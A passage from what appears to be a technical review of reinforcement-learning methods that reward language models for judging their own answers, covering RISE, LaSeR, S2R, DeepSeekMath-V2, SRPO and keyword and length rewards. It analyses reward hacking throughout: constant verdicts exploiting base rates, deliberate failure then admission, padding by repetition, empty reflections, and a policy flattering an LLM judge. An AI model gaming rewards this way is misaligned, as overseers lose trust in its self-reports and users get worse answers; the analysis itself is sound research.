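5. A single update trains the model on the solutions and the judgments together.

If the model boxes 398 as the answer to 17 × 24, the solution earns −0.5. When the model then judges that solution, it earns 1 for writing "−0.5" and −0.5 for writing "1". The answer key determines both rewards, so no human or second model has to grade the judgments.

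Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,523 of the harder MATH problems. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies. Their baseline was outcome-only training, with the same settings but no judgments.

The solutions in step 3 come from the current policy. To test whether this matters, the team built an offline version, in which the model judged a fixed set of solutions written by the finished baseline. The offline version solved problems about as well as the online one but was much less accurate at judging its own solutions. Kumar and colleagues had found the same mismatch in supervised fine-tuning.

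The team also varied the number of judgments, from none to as many as there were solutions. Verdict accuracy kept rising with more judgments, but solving accuracy rose, dipped slightly and rose again, so the results give little guidance on the best mix of judgments and solutions. Chen and colleagues later trained on verdicts alone.

### A large gain in verdict accuracy

The figures below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, shows how accurate the best constant verdict would have been on RISE's own answers.

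| Model | Solving accuracy: baseline → RISE | Verdict accuracy: baseline → RISE | Best constant verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0% → 24.4% | 26.8% → 74.5% | 77.4% |
| 3B | 32.5% → 33.5% | 35.8% → 74.3% | 72.2% |
| 7B | 41.7% → 42.9% | 46.6% → 69.2% | 69.4% |

Solving accuracy hardly changed, and most of the gain for the two larger models comes from AMC 2023, a competition set of only 40 questions. But verdict accuracy nearly tripled for the smallest model, and Liu and colleagues present this as evidence of strong self-verification skills.

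The baseline's verdict accuracy is close to its solving accuracy in every row. A model that approves nearly all its answers would show this pattern, because its verdicts would be right about as often as its answers are. The match also holds on individual benchmarks. The 7B baseline solved 74.5% of MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, and correctly judged 75.9% of its answers.

On hard benchmarks, most answers are wrong, so a model that rejects everything will usually be right. RISE-1.5B solved 2.9% of its attempts at AIME 2024. Rejecting every attempt would have been right 97.1% of the time, whereas RISE's verdicts were right 85.0% of the time. The last column shows the accuracy of the better fixed verdict, "always right" or "always wrong", on each benchmark, averaged over the five. RISE's verdict accuracy is below this average at 1.5B, slightly above it at 3B and roughly equal to it at 7B.

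One detail of the scoring favors RISE in this comparison. A verdict counts as correct only if it matches the response's score, which has three possible values, so a policy that always wrote "−0.5" would be wrong on responses with no boxed answer and score somewhat below the last column. But a policy could avoid that loss by checking whether the response has a boxed answer, without judging any mathematics.

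### What RISE's verdicts do contain

RISE's verdicts are informative even though their overall accuracy only matches that of a constant verdict. On MATH-500, RISE-7B solved 74.8% of attempts, and its verdicts were right 83.8% of the time. To score that high, it must have rejected at least 36% of its wrong answers, even if it approved every right one. The smaller models beat the constant verdict on MATH-500 by wider margins, with 75.9% against 54.6% at 1.5B and 81.0% against 64.3% at 3B.

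Results on the other benchmarks are less favorable. On Minerva Math, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, RISE-7B correctly judged 48.6% of its answers. It would have scored 65.4% by rejecting every answer.

Majority voting provides a separate test of the verdicts. Liu and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and gave more weight to those the model approved. Under their formula, a constant verdict leaves the winner unchanged, so any gain must come from verdicts that vary. With four samples per question, the weighting added 1.9 points for RISE-7B, so its verdicts carried some useful information. The gain for RISE-3B was 0.2 points, which is too small to show much.

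The base-rate problem affects training as well as evaluation. If 80% of a model's boxed answers are wrong, a model that always writes "−0.5" gets an average verdict reward of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, out of a maximum of 1. It can therefore get most of the reward without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Liu and colleagues found that the verdict reward rose faster than the solving reward, and suggested that models may learn to verify more readily than they learn to solve. Learning to reject most answers would produce a similar curve, especially for the 1.5B model, which solved only 2.0% of MATH-500 before training.

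### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the share of right answers approved and the share of wrong answers rejected, so the two groups count equally whatever their sizes.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 10 are right. One judge rejects all 100. Another approves 8 of the 10 right answers and rejects 72 of the 90 wrong ones.

| Judge | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
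|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 90% | 50% |
| Approves 8 of 10, rejects 72 of 90 | 80% | 80% |

Plain accuracy favors the judge that never looks at the answers. Balanced accuracy favors the judge that can tell them apart.

Readers often can't calculate balanced accuracy from plain accuracy and solving accuracy alone. RISE-7B solved 12.5% of its AIME attempts, and 75.0% of its verdicts on them were right. If every attempt had a boxed answer, its balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 43% to 86%. A paper therefore needs to report how many right answers the model approved and how many wrong ones it rejected.

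AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each, so RISE-1.5B's 2.9% amounts to seven right answers. Changing the verdict on one of those seven would move the balanced accuracy by about seven points.

Youden's index is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so an uninformative verdict scores zero. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a paper on faulty answer checkers, cites a result by Rad and colleagues that noise in a checker changes how long training takes, but not where it ends up, as long as this index stays positive. It also cites work in which systematic errors slowed training, stalled it or made it collapse. A verdict that will later serve as a reward therefore needs a balanced accuracy above 50%, but meeting that threshold does not protect against systematic errors.

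### More checking words in the solutions

Liu and colleagues also looked for effects on the solutions themselves. They counted responses containing "verify", "verifying", "recheck", "validate" or "re-evaluate", and measured how often those responses were right.

| Model | Responses with a checking word: baseline → RISE | Accuracy of those responses: baseline → RISE |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 7.75% → 7.80% | 20.3% → 23.6% |
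| 3B | 7.85% → 8.94% | 20.0% → 21.7% |
| 7B | 5.45% → 6.50% | 26.7% → 33.2% |

The paper concludes that RISE produces more verification, and that it is more often correct. The 7B result looks strongest almost entirely because of AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 8.7% to 38.5%. With 40 questions and eight responses to each, those percentages correspond to 2 right answers out of 23 and 10 out of 26. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 0.7 points, and accuracy on Minerva Math fell by 7 points.

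Some of the underlying figures may also contain copying errors. The 1.5B model's OlympiadBench results are identical in the frequency and accuracy halves of the paper's detailed table, and so are the 3B model's AMC results.

Even reliable counts of this kind would not show that checking helped, because they do not record whether the check approved or rejected anything.

The paper's example better shows what an empty check looks like. The problem asks for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The baseline proposes 222, writes "Let's verify", confirms that 222 is divisible by 2 and 3, and concludes that it is a multiple of 30 without testing divisibility by 5. RISE proposes 2220 and checks both the final zero and the digit sum. This check covers what the problem requires, though a single approval of a right answer proves little.

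### Reading the verdict from one token

RISE has to generate a separate response for each verdict. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, obtain a verdict from a single extra token. The method relies on the fact that a model still assigns next-token probabilities after the marker that ends its response. Yang and colleagues choose a special token that the model never uses and train the model to make it slightly more probable after a right solution. The verdict is this score:

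score = β × (ln P(token | question, solution) − c)

Here c is the token's average log-probability before training, about −23 for the Qwen models, and β is 0.1. A score above 0.5 means "right".

Training adds a squared error, (score − r)², to the ordinary GRPO loss with a weight of 0.1, where r is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. The token's target probability is e⁻²³ (about one in ten billion) after a wrong solution and e⁻¹³ (about two in a million) after a right one. A program can easily measure the difference, but both probabilities are so low that the model will almost never write the token.

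The score comes from a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. If a one-token verdict earns reward r̂, the best policy satisfies

r̂ = β × ln(P_policy(verdict) ÷ P_reference(verdict)) + β × ln Z

Z is the sum, over all possible tokens, of each token's reference probability times e^(reward/β). It is usually hard to calculate, so earlier methods could not simply drop the last term. When the verdict is an unused token, however, the rewarded verdict adds only e⁻²³ × e¹⁰, about two millionths, so Z is almost exactly 1 and its logarithm is almost zero. A common word such as "Yes" might have a reference probability near e⁻⁹ and add as much as 2.7, which would put Z too far from 1 for the approximation to hold.

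A simpler method is to train the model to predict a "right" token with a probability close to 1. Yang and colleagues tried this and found that it interfered with learning to solve problems. Training the model to give the token a probability of two in a million disturbs it much less.

They also dealt with the base-rate problem during training by weighting the errors in each step so that right solutions as a group counted as much as wrong ones. Without the weights, a policy that gave every solution the same score would do best by setting that score to the share of right solutions. If 90% were right, its average squared error would be only 0.09. With the weights, the best constant score is 0.5 and its error is always 0.25, so the policy gains more by telling right solutions from wrong ones.

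The paper scores verdicts with F1, which it defines as the harmonic mean of the share of right answers approved and the share of wrong answers rejected. A model that always gives the same verdict scores zero. Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of the same two shares, so it is always at least as high as this F1 score. The constant-verdict column and the accuracy averages below are again calculated here from the paper's results.

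| Starting model | Verdict accuracy: GRPO → LaSeR | Best constant verdict | F1: GRPO → LaSeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 63.8% → 78.2% | 69.3% | 51.0 → 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% → 86.3% | 72.6% | 49.2 → 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 60.9% → 85.6% | 72.7% | 38.8 → 77.6 |

LaSeR beats the constant verdict by 9 to 14 points, a much clearer result than RISE's. The comparison is approximate because the verdict figures leave out solutions with no final answer. The baseline also had a harder task, since it had to judge its answers in response to a written request, which it had not been trained to do.

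The models' verdicts on their own answers compared well with those of separate judges. Qwen2.5-7B reached an F1 score of 79.6 on its own answers, and a reward model with 72 billion parameters reached 80.0 on the same answers. The gap was wider for the 3B model, which scored 72.5 to the reward model's 77.9. The verdicts were weaker outside mathematics, with F1 scores of 65 to 70 during training on general reasoning questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the training signal was noisy because they used a small model to mark those answers.

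LaSeR's verdict comes after the answer is complete, so it cannot change that answer. The verdict depends on whether the answer is correct, but it affects the final answer only if a program uses it to rank or weight several answers. The result also shows that a model can give an informative verdict without writing any checking text.

### Putting verdicts inside the response

*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose fine-tuned starting point the previous section described, trains the model to alternate between attempts and checks. A verdict of "incorrect" leads to another attempt and a verdict of "correct" ends the response, so every verdict has some influence on the final answer.

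They compared two rewards. The outcome-level reward gives the whole response 1 if its last attempt is right and −1 if it is wrong. The process-level reward scores every step:

- an attempt earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong; and
- a check earns 1 if its verdict matches the answer key and −1 if it does not.

The process-level reward compares each step only with other steps that have the same reward history. For example, an attempt that follows one wrong attempt and one correct rejection is compared only with other attempts that follow the same sequence. Otherwise, a third attempt at a hard problem could be rated poorly merely because first attempts at easy problems succeed more often.

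The first three columns below show the paper's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last two are calculated from the first three, assuming that every check ended in a readable verdict.

| Training | Verdict accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Approved answers that were right | Right answers approved | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 61.6% | 66.8% | 84.9% | 60% | 63% |
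| With process-level reward | 74.6% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 77% | 71% |
| With outcome-level reward | 66.5% | 70.1% | 87.9% | 65% | 68% |

Rewarding correct verdicts raised verdict accuracy by 13 points. The gain came from approving more right answers, while the model became slightly worse at catching its own errors. Balanced accuracy still rose, so the improvement is real, but a user who mainly wants errors caught would prefer the model trained with the outcome-level reward.

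Outcome-level training also improved the verdicts, although it didn't reward them directly. In S2R's format, when the model wrongly approves an answer, the response ends with that answer, so a bad verdict can lose the model its final reward.

The verdict reward did not reliably improve the final answers. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 62.0% with the process-level reward and 62.4% with the outcome-level reward, up from 59.3% after fine-tuning. Qwen2-7B averaged 44.2% and 44.1%, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 38.2% and 40.3%.

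Ma and colleagues encountered the base-rate problem when they chose which kind of checking to teach. A model can check an answer by solving the problem again or by testing the answer against the problem's conditions. If 27 plus twice a number is 39 and the proposed answer is 6, the second kind of check computes 27 + 2 × 6 and compares the result with 39.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, verdicts were 77.3% accurate when the model solved the problem again and 61.6% accurate when it tested its answer. On first attempts, however, solving again approved 91.2% of right answers and rejected 56.7% of wrong ones, while testing approved 82.8% and rejected 68.0%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, was therefore slightly lower for solving again (73.9%) than for testing (75.4%). For Qwen2-7B, solving again had the higher balanced accuracy, at 78.8% against 73.1%. The team chose testing for all models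 because its two error rates were closer together.

Checks of later attempts must have been considerably less accurate than checks of first attempts. Overall accuracy, which includes both, was 61.6%, lower than either of the rates for first attempts, 82.8% and 68.0%.

The skill transferred unevenly to other subjects. After outcome-level training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rejected 72.2% of its wrong answers on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several facts, but only 29.0% on FOLIO, a set of logic problems. Both rates were slightly lower than before the reinforcement learning.

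### Rewarding an honest assessment of a proof

An answer key cannot be used to grade a proof, because a proof can reach a true statement through invalid steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the key with a trained verifier and rewards the model that writes the proofs, called the prover, for assessing its own work accurately.

They started with 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier writes an analysis of a proof and its own score s′. If the expert's score is s, the verifier earns

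R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This reward has a gap. A verifier can give a flawed proof the right score and still describe faults that are not there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier on expert ratings of such analyses. It judges whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score, and its rating multiplies the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. With the meta-verifier's rating in the reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and scoring accuracy did not fall. The meta-verifier also produced these quality figures, so the verifier may have learned what the meta-verifier rates highly as well as becoming more truthful.

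The prover needed training of its own. When Shao and colleagues prompted it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. They changed its reward to

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof and R_Z rates the prover's assessment. R_Z multiplies R_score, which compares the prover's own score with the verifier's, by the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. If that rating is perfect and the layout correct, the rewards are as follows.

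| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover gives itself 1 | Prover gives itself 0.5 | Prover gives itself 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

An accurate assessment earns the most in every row. The prover's instructions explain the same incentives and add a warning: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

A graded score can encourage a model to hedge. *V₁* (2026) trains a model to solve problems and to compare pairs of its own solutions, rating each from 1 to 10. The paper warns that middling ratings reduce the risk of being very wrong but are useless for telling solutions apart, so it rewards only ratings near the ends of the scale. DeepSeekMath-V2's formula creates less incentive to hedge. If a proof's true score is either 0 or 1, a self-score of 0.5 never earns more on average than whichever of those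 two scores is more likely.

The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Mathematicians checked the proofs. The results depended on a very large search, which started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof and ran for up to 16 rounds of refinement. The experiments include no prover trained without the 0.24 for self-assessment, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

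The evidence on self-assessment is more direct but less independent. On shortlisted Olympiad problems, Shao and colleagues ran 32 attempts at each problem and kept the proof that the prover itself scored highest. A verifier scored these proofs well above the average attempt, but the prover had learned to predict that same verifier's judgments, so a proof with an error that both models miss would count as a success.

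The prover and verifier may well share errors, because each prover started from a copy of the verifier. Model-generated labels also completely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. The team reports that these labels agreed well with experts in quality checks, but verdicts made without a reference answer raise separate problems. *Wrong the Same Way* advises auditors to check whether the wrong answers a verifier accepts are ones the model already gives across many prompts. The same check would be useful for a prover and verifier with a common origin.

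### When the verdict's reward reaches the solution

In RISE, the verdict is a separate response with its own reward. Training on verdicts also affects how the model solves problems, because both tasks use the same weights, but no solution gets a higher reward for being easy to judge. S2R's process-level reward likewise scores attempts and checks separately.

DeepSeekMath-V2 gives a single reward to the proof and its assessment. Under GRPO, an accurate assessment therefore also earns reward for every token of the proof, so the prover is rewarded for writing proofs it can assess reliably. This may encourage clear proofs. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points to older research on prover-verifier games, which train models to give answers a verifier can check.

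The same incentive can cost accuracy. Suppose a prover can choose between two methods, and each proof turns out either right or wrong.

| Method | Proof is right | Prover judges it correctly | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenious | 62% | 70% | 0.76 × 0.62 + 0.24 × 0.70 = 0.64 |
| Routine | 58% | 90% | 0.76 × 0.58 + 0.24 × 0.90 = 0.66 |

The routine method receives more reward even though it produces fewer correct proofs. A user who has to decide which proofs to trust might prefer it, but someone who wants as many correct proofs as possible would not.

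In an extreme case, the prover could write a hopeless proof on purpose and collect the reward for admitting it. Let a be the weight on the solution and b the weight on the verdict. The hopeless proof earns b. An honest attempt with a chance q of being right, which the prover then calls wrong, earns

a × q + b × (1 − q) = b + (a − b) × q

A prover that fails deliberately and judges its answer wrong earns the verdict's weight. An honest attempt judged wrong earns at least as much on average, provided the solution's weight is at least as large as the verdict's. Weights of 0.76 for the solution and 0.24 for the verdict meet that condition. If a designer swapped them, deliberate failure would earn 0.76. On a problem the prover solves 20% of the time, an honest attempt would earn an average of 0.66 if the prover judged its answer wrong and 0.20 if it judged its answer right. A designer who uses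 a single reward for both parts should therefore keep the verdict's weight below the solution's.

LaSeR has a weaker connection of this kind. After a warm-up period, Yang and colleagues calculate each solution's relative score twice, once from the answer key and once from the model's own verdict score, and combine the two with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. In a group of eight solutions with at least one right answer, the small weight on the verdict keeps every wrong solution's total below zero, whatever the model's verdict. If all eight are wrong, they score the same on the answer key, so the model's own score determines which ones training reinforces. The method leaves out the verdict-based part when the eight verdict scores barely differ, as they should in this case if the verdicts are accurate.

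Including the model's own score raised Qwen2.5-7B's average solving accuracy from 41.1% to 42.7%, and raised that of the other two models by 0.4 and 0.1 points. On general reasoning questions, where the verdicts were less reliable, including the score reduced performance, and Yang and colleagues left it out.

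## Rewarding the visible signs of reflection

A designer needs an answer key or a trained verifier to reward a correct verdict, but only a few lines of code to reward the visible signs of reflection. The code can look for tags around a reflection, count words such as "wait" or "verify", or measure a response's length, even when nobody knows the answer. But it measures neither link of a real check. Designers therefore add these rewards to an outcome reward and hope that the policy will earn them by checking its work, not by imitating the signs.

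### Counting words

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, paid a model directly for using certain words. Each response earned

R = min(A, 20) ÷ 20 + C

where C is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A is meant to be the number of "reasoning actions" in the response, but the program simply counted five words: "however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively". The team capped the count at 20 so that the model would not learn only to write keywords. Of the five words, only "verify" names a check, and "but" turns up in almost any long piece of English.

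Under this formula, a right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so keywords can't make up for a wrong answer. But they can still determine what a policy learns when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. Suppose GRPO samples eight wrong responses, seven with no keywords and one with a single "but". The seven earn −1 and the other earns −0.95. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the response with the "but" gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would with twenty keywords. Shrinking the bonus wouldn't change that advantage, but leaving such groups out of training would prevent the policy from learning from it.

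Chen, Min and colleagues report that the keyword bonus did not reduce accuracy, unlike the other methods in the same experiment, all of which aimed at longer responses. But steady accuracy does not show that the extra words came with extra checks.

The team also tried a training prompt that told the model to verify its steps and to use phrases such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "double check". A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this prompt was about as accurate as one trained with a plain prompt, and it wrote shorter responses. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with this prompt than with the plain one.

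Reflection words and accuracy sometimes rise together without a bonus for those words. When the same team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model mainly on right answers, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 2.1% to 37.1%, and words such as "verify" and "wait" became more common. But in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 52.0% to 77.4% with no marked rise in "wait", "recheck" or "alternatively".

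Yeo and colleagues found in another experiment that reflection words became more common as accuracy fell. They lowered the discount factor on the reward for correctness from 1 to 0.99 per token, so a token written 500 tokens before the end received less than 1% of the credit. The model wrote "alternatively" more often and quickly abandoned approaches that did not lead straight to an answer. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 47.9%, compared with 57.8% without the discount and 50.4% before reinforcement learning.

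A model can also keep checking its answers after it stops describing the checks. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on the number game Countdown. At first the model wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training it tried combinations until it found the answer, without commenting on each. A keyword bonus would have rewarded the model for keeping the comments.

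### Paying for length

Length is an even weaker sign of reflection. Chen, Min and colleagues also tested a reward that replaces the keyword count with the response's length as a share of the maximum. They had already found that, for three models DeepSeek trained on R1's output, wrong responses to 500 MATH problems averaged roughly three to four times as many tokens as right ones. Harder questions probably explain much of the gap, because they lead to both longer responses and more errors. Even so, a reward for length goes disproportionately to wrong answers.

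Two of the team's other methods kept the reward the same but changed which responses the model learned from. One used only questions where the right responses were longer on average than the wrong ones. The other used questions where the longest right response was longer than the shortest wrong one, and trained the model on those two responses. Under all the methods, accuracy fell as responses grew longer and more of them hit the length limit before reaching an answer. The team concludes that longer responses result from better reasoning rather than cause it.

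Yeo and colleagues had a more practical reason to reward length. Under a plain outcome reward, their models' responses kept growing until they no longer fitted in the available space, and training accuracy collapsed. The team replaced the plain reward with one that prefers short right answers and long wrong ones, on the theory that a model should think longer about problems it can't yet solve. In one of their set-ups, the reward follows a cosine curve between these values:

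| Length as a share of the limit | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| One quarter | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| One half | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| Three quarters | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under the limit | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| At the limit | −10.00 | −10.00 |

The curve stabilized training and improved results on other benchmarks, but it also let the policy earn reward without solving the problem. Suppose the policy gives a wrong answer at half the length limit. Finding the right answer at the same length would gain 6.5 points. Padding the wrong answer almost to the limit would gain 5 points every time.

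Yeo and colleagues found that, with enough training, the model padded its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. The word "alternatively" became rarer over the same period, so the extra text contained fewer new approaches. The problem was worst when training accuracy was low, because the reward then encouraged length most strongly.

Their remedy was a penalty on repetition. A program looks for any run of tokens that has already appeared in the response and subtracts from the reward for every token in the repeat. In the set-up shown above, a run is 40 tokens long and the penalty is 0.05 per repeated token, so filling 1,000 tokens with copied text lowers the reward by 50 points, far more than the response can gain from its length. The penalty shortened the responses and raised benchmark scores. It catches only exact repeats, so a policy could still get the reward for length by padding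 with varied text.

A simpler length reward failed more severely. When the team gave a reward of 0 for a very short correct answer and up to 10 for a very long one, responses quickly became much longer and the model became less able to finish within the length limit.

### How SRPO pays for reflection

In *SRPO* (June 2025), Wan, Dou and colleagues combine rewards for the form of a response with a reward for its result. The method is for models that answer questions about images, and they tested it on versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each response contains a first solution, a reflection on it and a second solution.

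Training begins with a cold start, a round of supervised fine-tuning that teaches the model this layout. The team had the Qwen models answer a large set of problems and selected 10,000 responses, about 30% right and 70% wrong. They gave o4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, each response with the correct answer and asked it for a critique. The model trained on the first response, the critique and the correct answer, in that order.

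These examples have two weaknesses. The critic had the correct answer, so it could point out a flaw with confidence. The trained model has no basis for that confidence when it reviews its own work. The training loss, as the paper defines it, also includes the first response, so the model is also trained on first answers that are mostly wrong.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO follows, with these payments:

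| What the policy does | Payment |
|---|---|
| Puts its reasoning between the required tags | 0.5 |
| Gets the first answer right | 0.5 |
| Puts a reflection between the required tags | 0.25 |
| Keeps a right answer | 0.25 |
| Repairs a wrong answer | 0.5 |
| Fails to repair a wrong answer | 0 |
| Breaks a right answer | −0.25 |
| Writes a response of the target length | up to 0.1 |

The last payment equals

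0.1 × exp(−2 × |L − T| ÷ (M − T))

where L is the length of the whole response, T is twice the length of the first solution and M is two and a half times that length. The payment reaches 0.1 when the reflection and second solution together are as long as the first solution. It drops to 0.014 when they are half as long again, and a response that stopped after the first solution would earn only 0.002. The term discourages rambling, but it also pays the policy to double the length of every response, including those that need no second look.

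Leaving out the length term, a response with all its tags in place earns one of four totals:

| First → second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Right → right | 1.50 |
| Wrong → right | 1.25 |
| Right → wrong | 1.00 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0.75 |

Under Wan and colleagues' reward, a model never gains by making a deliberate first error, because even a certain repair earns less than two right answers. SCoRe's bonus could favor such errors if a designer credited the whole episode jointly. Wan and colleagues' reward also rises by 0.5 when the model repairs a wrong answer and falls by 0.5 when it breaks a right one, compared with leaving the answer alone.

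### What an empty reflection earns

Suppose a policy's first answers are right 60% of the time and its reflections never change an answer. It receives 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 for correct first answers and 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 for keeping them, for a total reward of 0.45.

Now suppose another policy has the same first-answer accuracy but really checks its work, repairing 15% of its wrong answers and breaking 2% of its right ones. Out of 100 responses, it keeps 58.8 right answers, breaks 1.2 and repairs 6. Its average pay is

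0.30 + 0.25 × 0.588 − 0.25 × 0.012 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.474

Checking raises the policy's accuracy from 60% to 64.8% but adds only 0.024 to its reward. The reflection tags alone add 0.25, about ten times as much. A reflection of the target length also adds about 0.098 compared with no reflection, roughly four times as much as checking does.

The same calculation works for any checker. The effectiveness term, which covers the four rewards for keeping, repairing or breaking an answer, averages half the gain in accuracy between attempts plus 0.25 times the first-answer accuracy. For checking to add as much reward as the tags do, the second answers would have to be 50 percentage points more accurate than the first, which is impossible for a policy that starts at 60% because it can gain at most 40 points.

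### What the group average cancels

A defender of SRPO could reply that average reward is the wrong measure, because GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group. If all eight responses contain the reflection tags, the 0.25 reward raises the group's average by 0.25 and leaves each response's score relative to the group unchanged. After the cold start has taught the model the layout, most responses should contain the tags, and the reward then affects only those that leave them out.

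This reply is right about the tags, but it also shows how little the policy loses by writing an empty reflection. If a policy never changes its first answer, its responses receive either 1.50 or 0.75 before the length term. GRPO then rescales these rewards to the same scores that outcome-only training would give, so the policy can keep improving its first answers while its reflections do nothing.

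Rewarding tags also prevents the policy from learning when to skip a reflection, because a response that omits one on an easy question loses the 0.25 tag reward and most of the length reward. Wan and colleagues' training prompt requires a reflection every time. In their worked example, the model reflects on 1 + 1 = 2 and concludes that its reasoning was correct but too brief.

The length reward varies between responses, so it does not cancel. If all eight responses had the same pair of outcomes, it alone could determine the scores, like the single "but" above. The team trained only on questions with accuracy between 0.1 and 0.9, which should exclude most such groups.

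A more serious problem is that the group comparison can turn against a successful repair. Suppose five of eight responses are right both times, one repairs a wrong answer and two stay wrong. Their rewards average 1.28, so the repaired response, at 1.25, falls just below the average. The resulting scores are:

| Response | Score under SRPO's reward | Score if only the final answer counts |
|---|---|---|
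| Right → right | +0.69 | +0.58 |
| Wrong → right | −0.10 | +0.58 |
| Wrong → wrong | −1.68 | −1.73 |

Under SRPO's reward, training makes every token of the repaired response slightly less probable, including the reflection that found the error, because GRPO spreads the reward for the first answer over the whole response. On a harder question, where two responses are right both times, one is wrong and then right, and five are wrong both times, the repaired response scores +0.76. The reward therefore encourages repairs mainly on questions that the policy usually gets wrong. A designer could avoid this by crediting each part of the response only with its own reward, as SCoRe and PAG do.

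### SRPO's results and ablations

The 7-billion-parameter version scored highest on seven of eight benchmarks among the open models of similar size that Wan and colleagues list, and missed first place on the eighth by 0.1 points. The larger version scored 78.5% on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, compared with 74.7% for the model it started from. It scored 38.5% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 30.0% for the starting model.

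The team retrained the smaller model without some parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. The third column below is calculated from the paper's results.

| Training of the 7B model | Physics | Average of the other four benchmarks | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 44.1% | 44.4% |
| Plain GRPO | 53.5% | 48.9% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with two rounds of thinking | 53.6% | 49.5% | 50.3% |
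| Full SRPO | 60.6% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| SRPO without the length term | 60.1% | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| SRPO without the effectiveness term | 58.8% | 50.3% | 52.0% |
| SRPO without the cold start | 58.6% | 49.4% | 51.2% |
| Cold start only | 48.5% | 46.1% | 46.6% |

Removing the effectiveness term from SRPO's reward lowers scores by 1.5 points on average, more than removing the length term does. Without the effectiveness term, no part of the reward depends on whether the second answer is right, yet the model still beats plain GRPO by 2.2 points, more than half of full SRPO's 3.7-point advantage.

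The cold start is one likely source of that remainder. It uses critiques from a stronger model and the correct answers to 10,000 problems, and plain GRPO appears to have had neither. The fairest test of the reward itself compares SRPO without the cold start to GRPO with two rounds of thinking, because both write two solutions. SRPO leads by 0.9 points, entirely because of the physics benchmark, and the two methods are level on the other four.

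The ablations never remove the 0.25 reward for tags, so we can't tell whether it helped. Wan and colleagues also don't report how often the second answer corrected a wrong first answer or replaced a right one with a wrong one. Without those rates, we can't rule out that the higher accuracy came from better first answers and that the reflections added little.

The published examples also raise doubts about what counts as a repair. One problem gives an angle of 123 degrees and asks for another. The model's first solution correctly argues that the two angles are equal, but then gives 57 as the answer. In its reflection, the model criticizes the correct argument and misses the contradiction between that argument and its answer. In its second solution, the model says that the problem does not specify how the angles are related, looks at the multiple-choice options and settles on 123. It receives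 the full 0.5 reward for a repair.

In a chemistry example, the model reasons that an element has 24 valence electrons and must therefore be chlorine. Chlorine has seven, and no main-group element has more than eight. The reflection calls this reasoning correct, suggests a shorter version and keeps the answer. The paper presents the example as useful simplification.

### Praise written for a judge

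A designer who distrusts keyword counts might ask another language model to judge whether a response looks careful. The policy can then earn reward by appearing careful to the judge. The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one such case. The team was training models to predict how a computer environment will respond to an action, such as what a terminal will print after a command.

A language model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency. The policy learned to add praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the scoring model's instructions that tended to raise its scores, but its predictions became no more accurate.

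These phrases appeared in predicted output rather than in a self-check, but much like "Double-checking: yes, that is correct", they assert success without evidence. A judge that responds to tone will reward them.

The team used three remedies:

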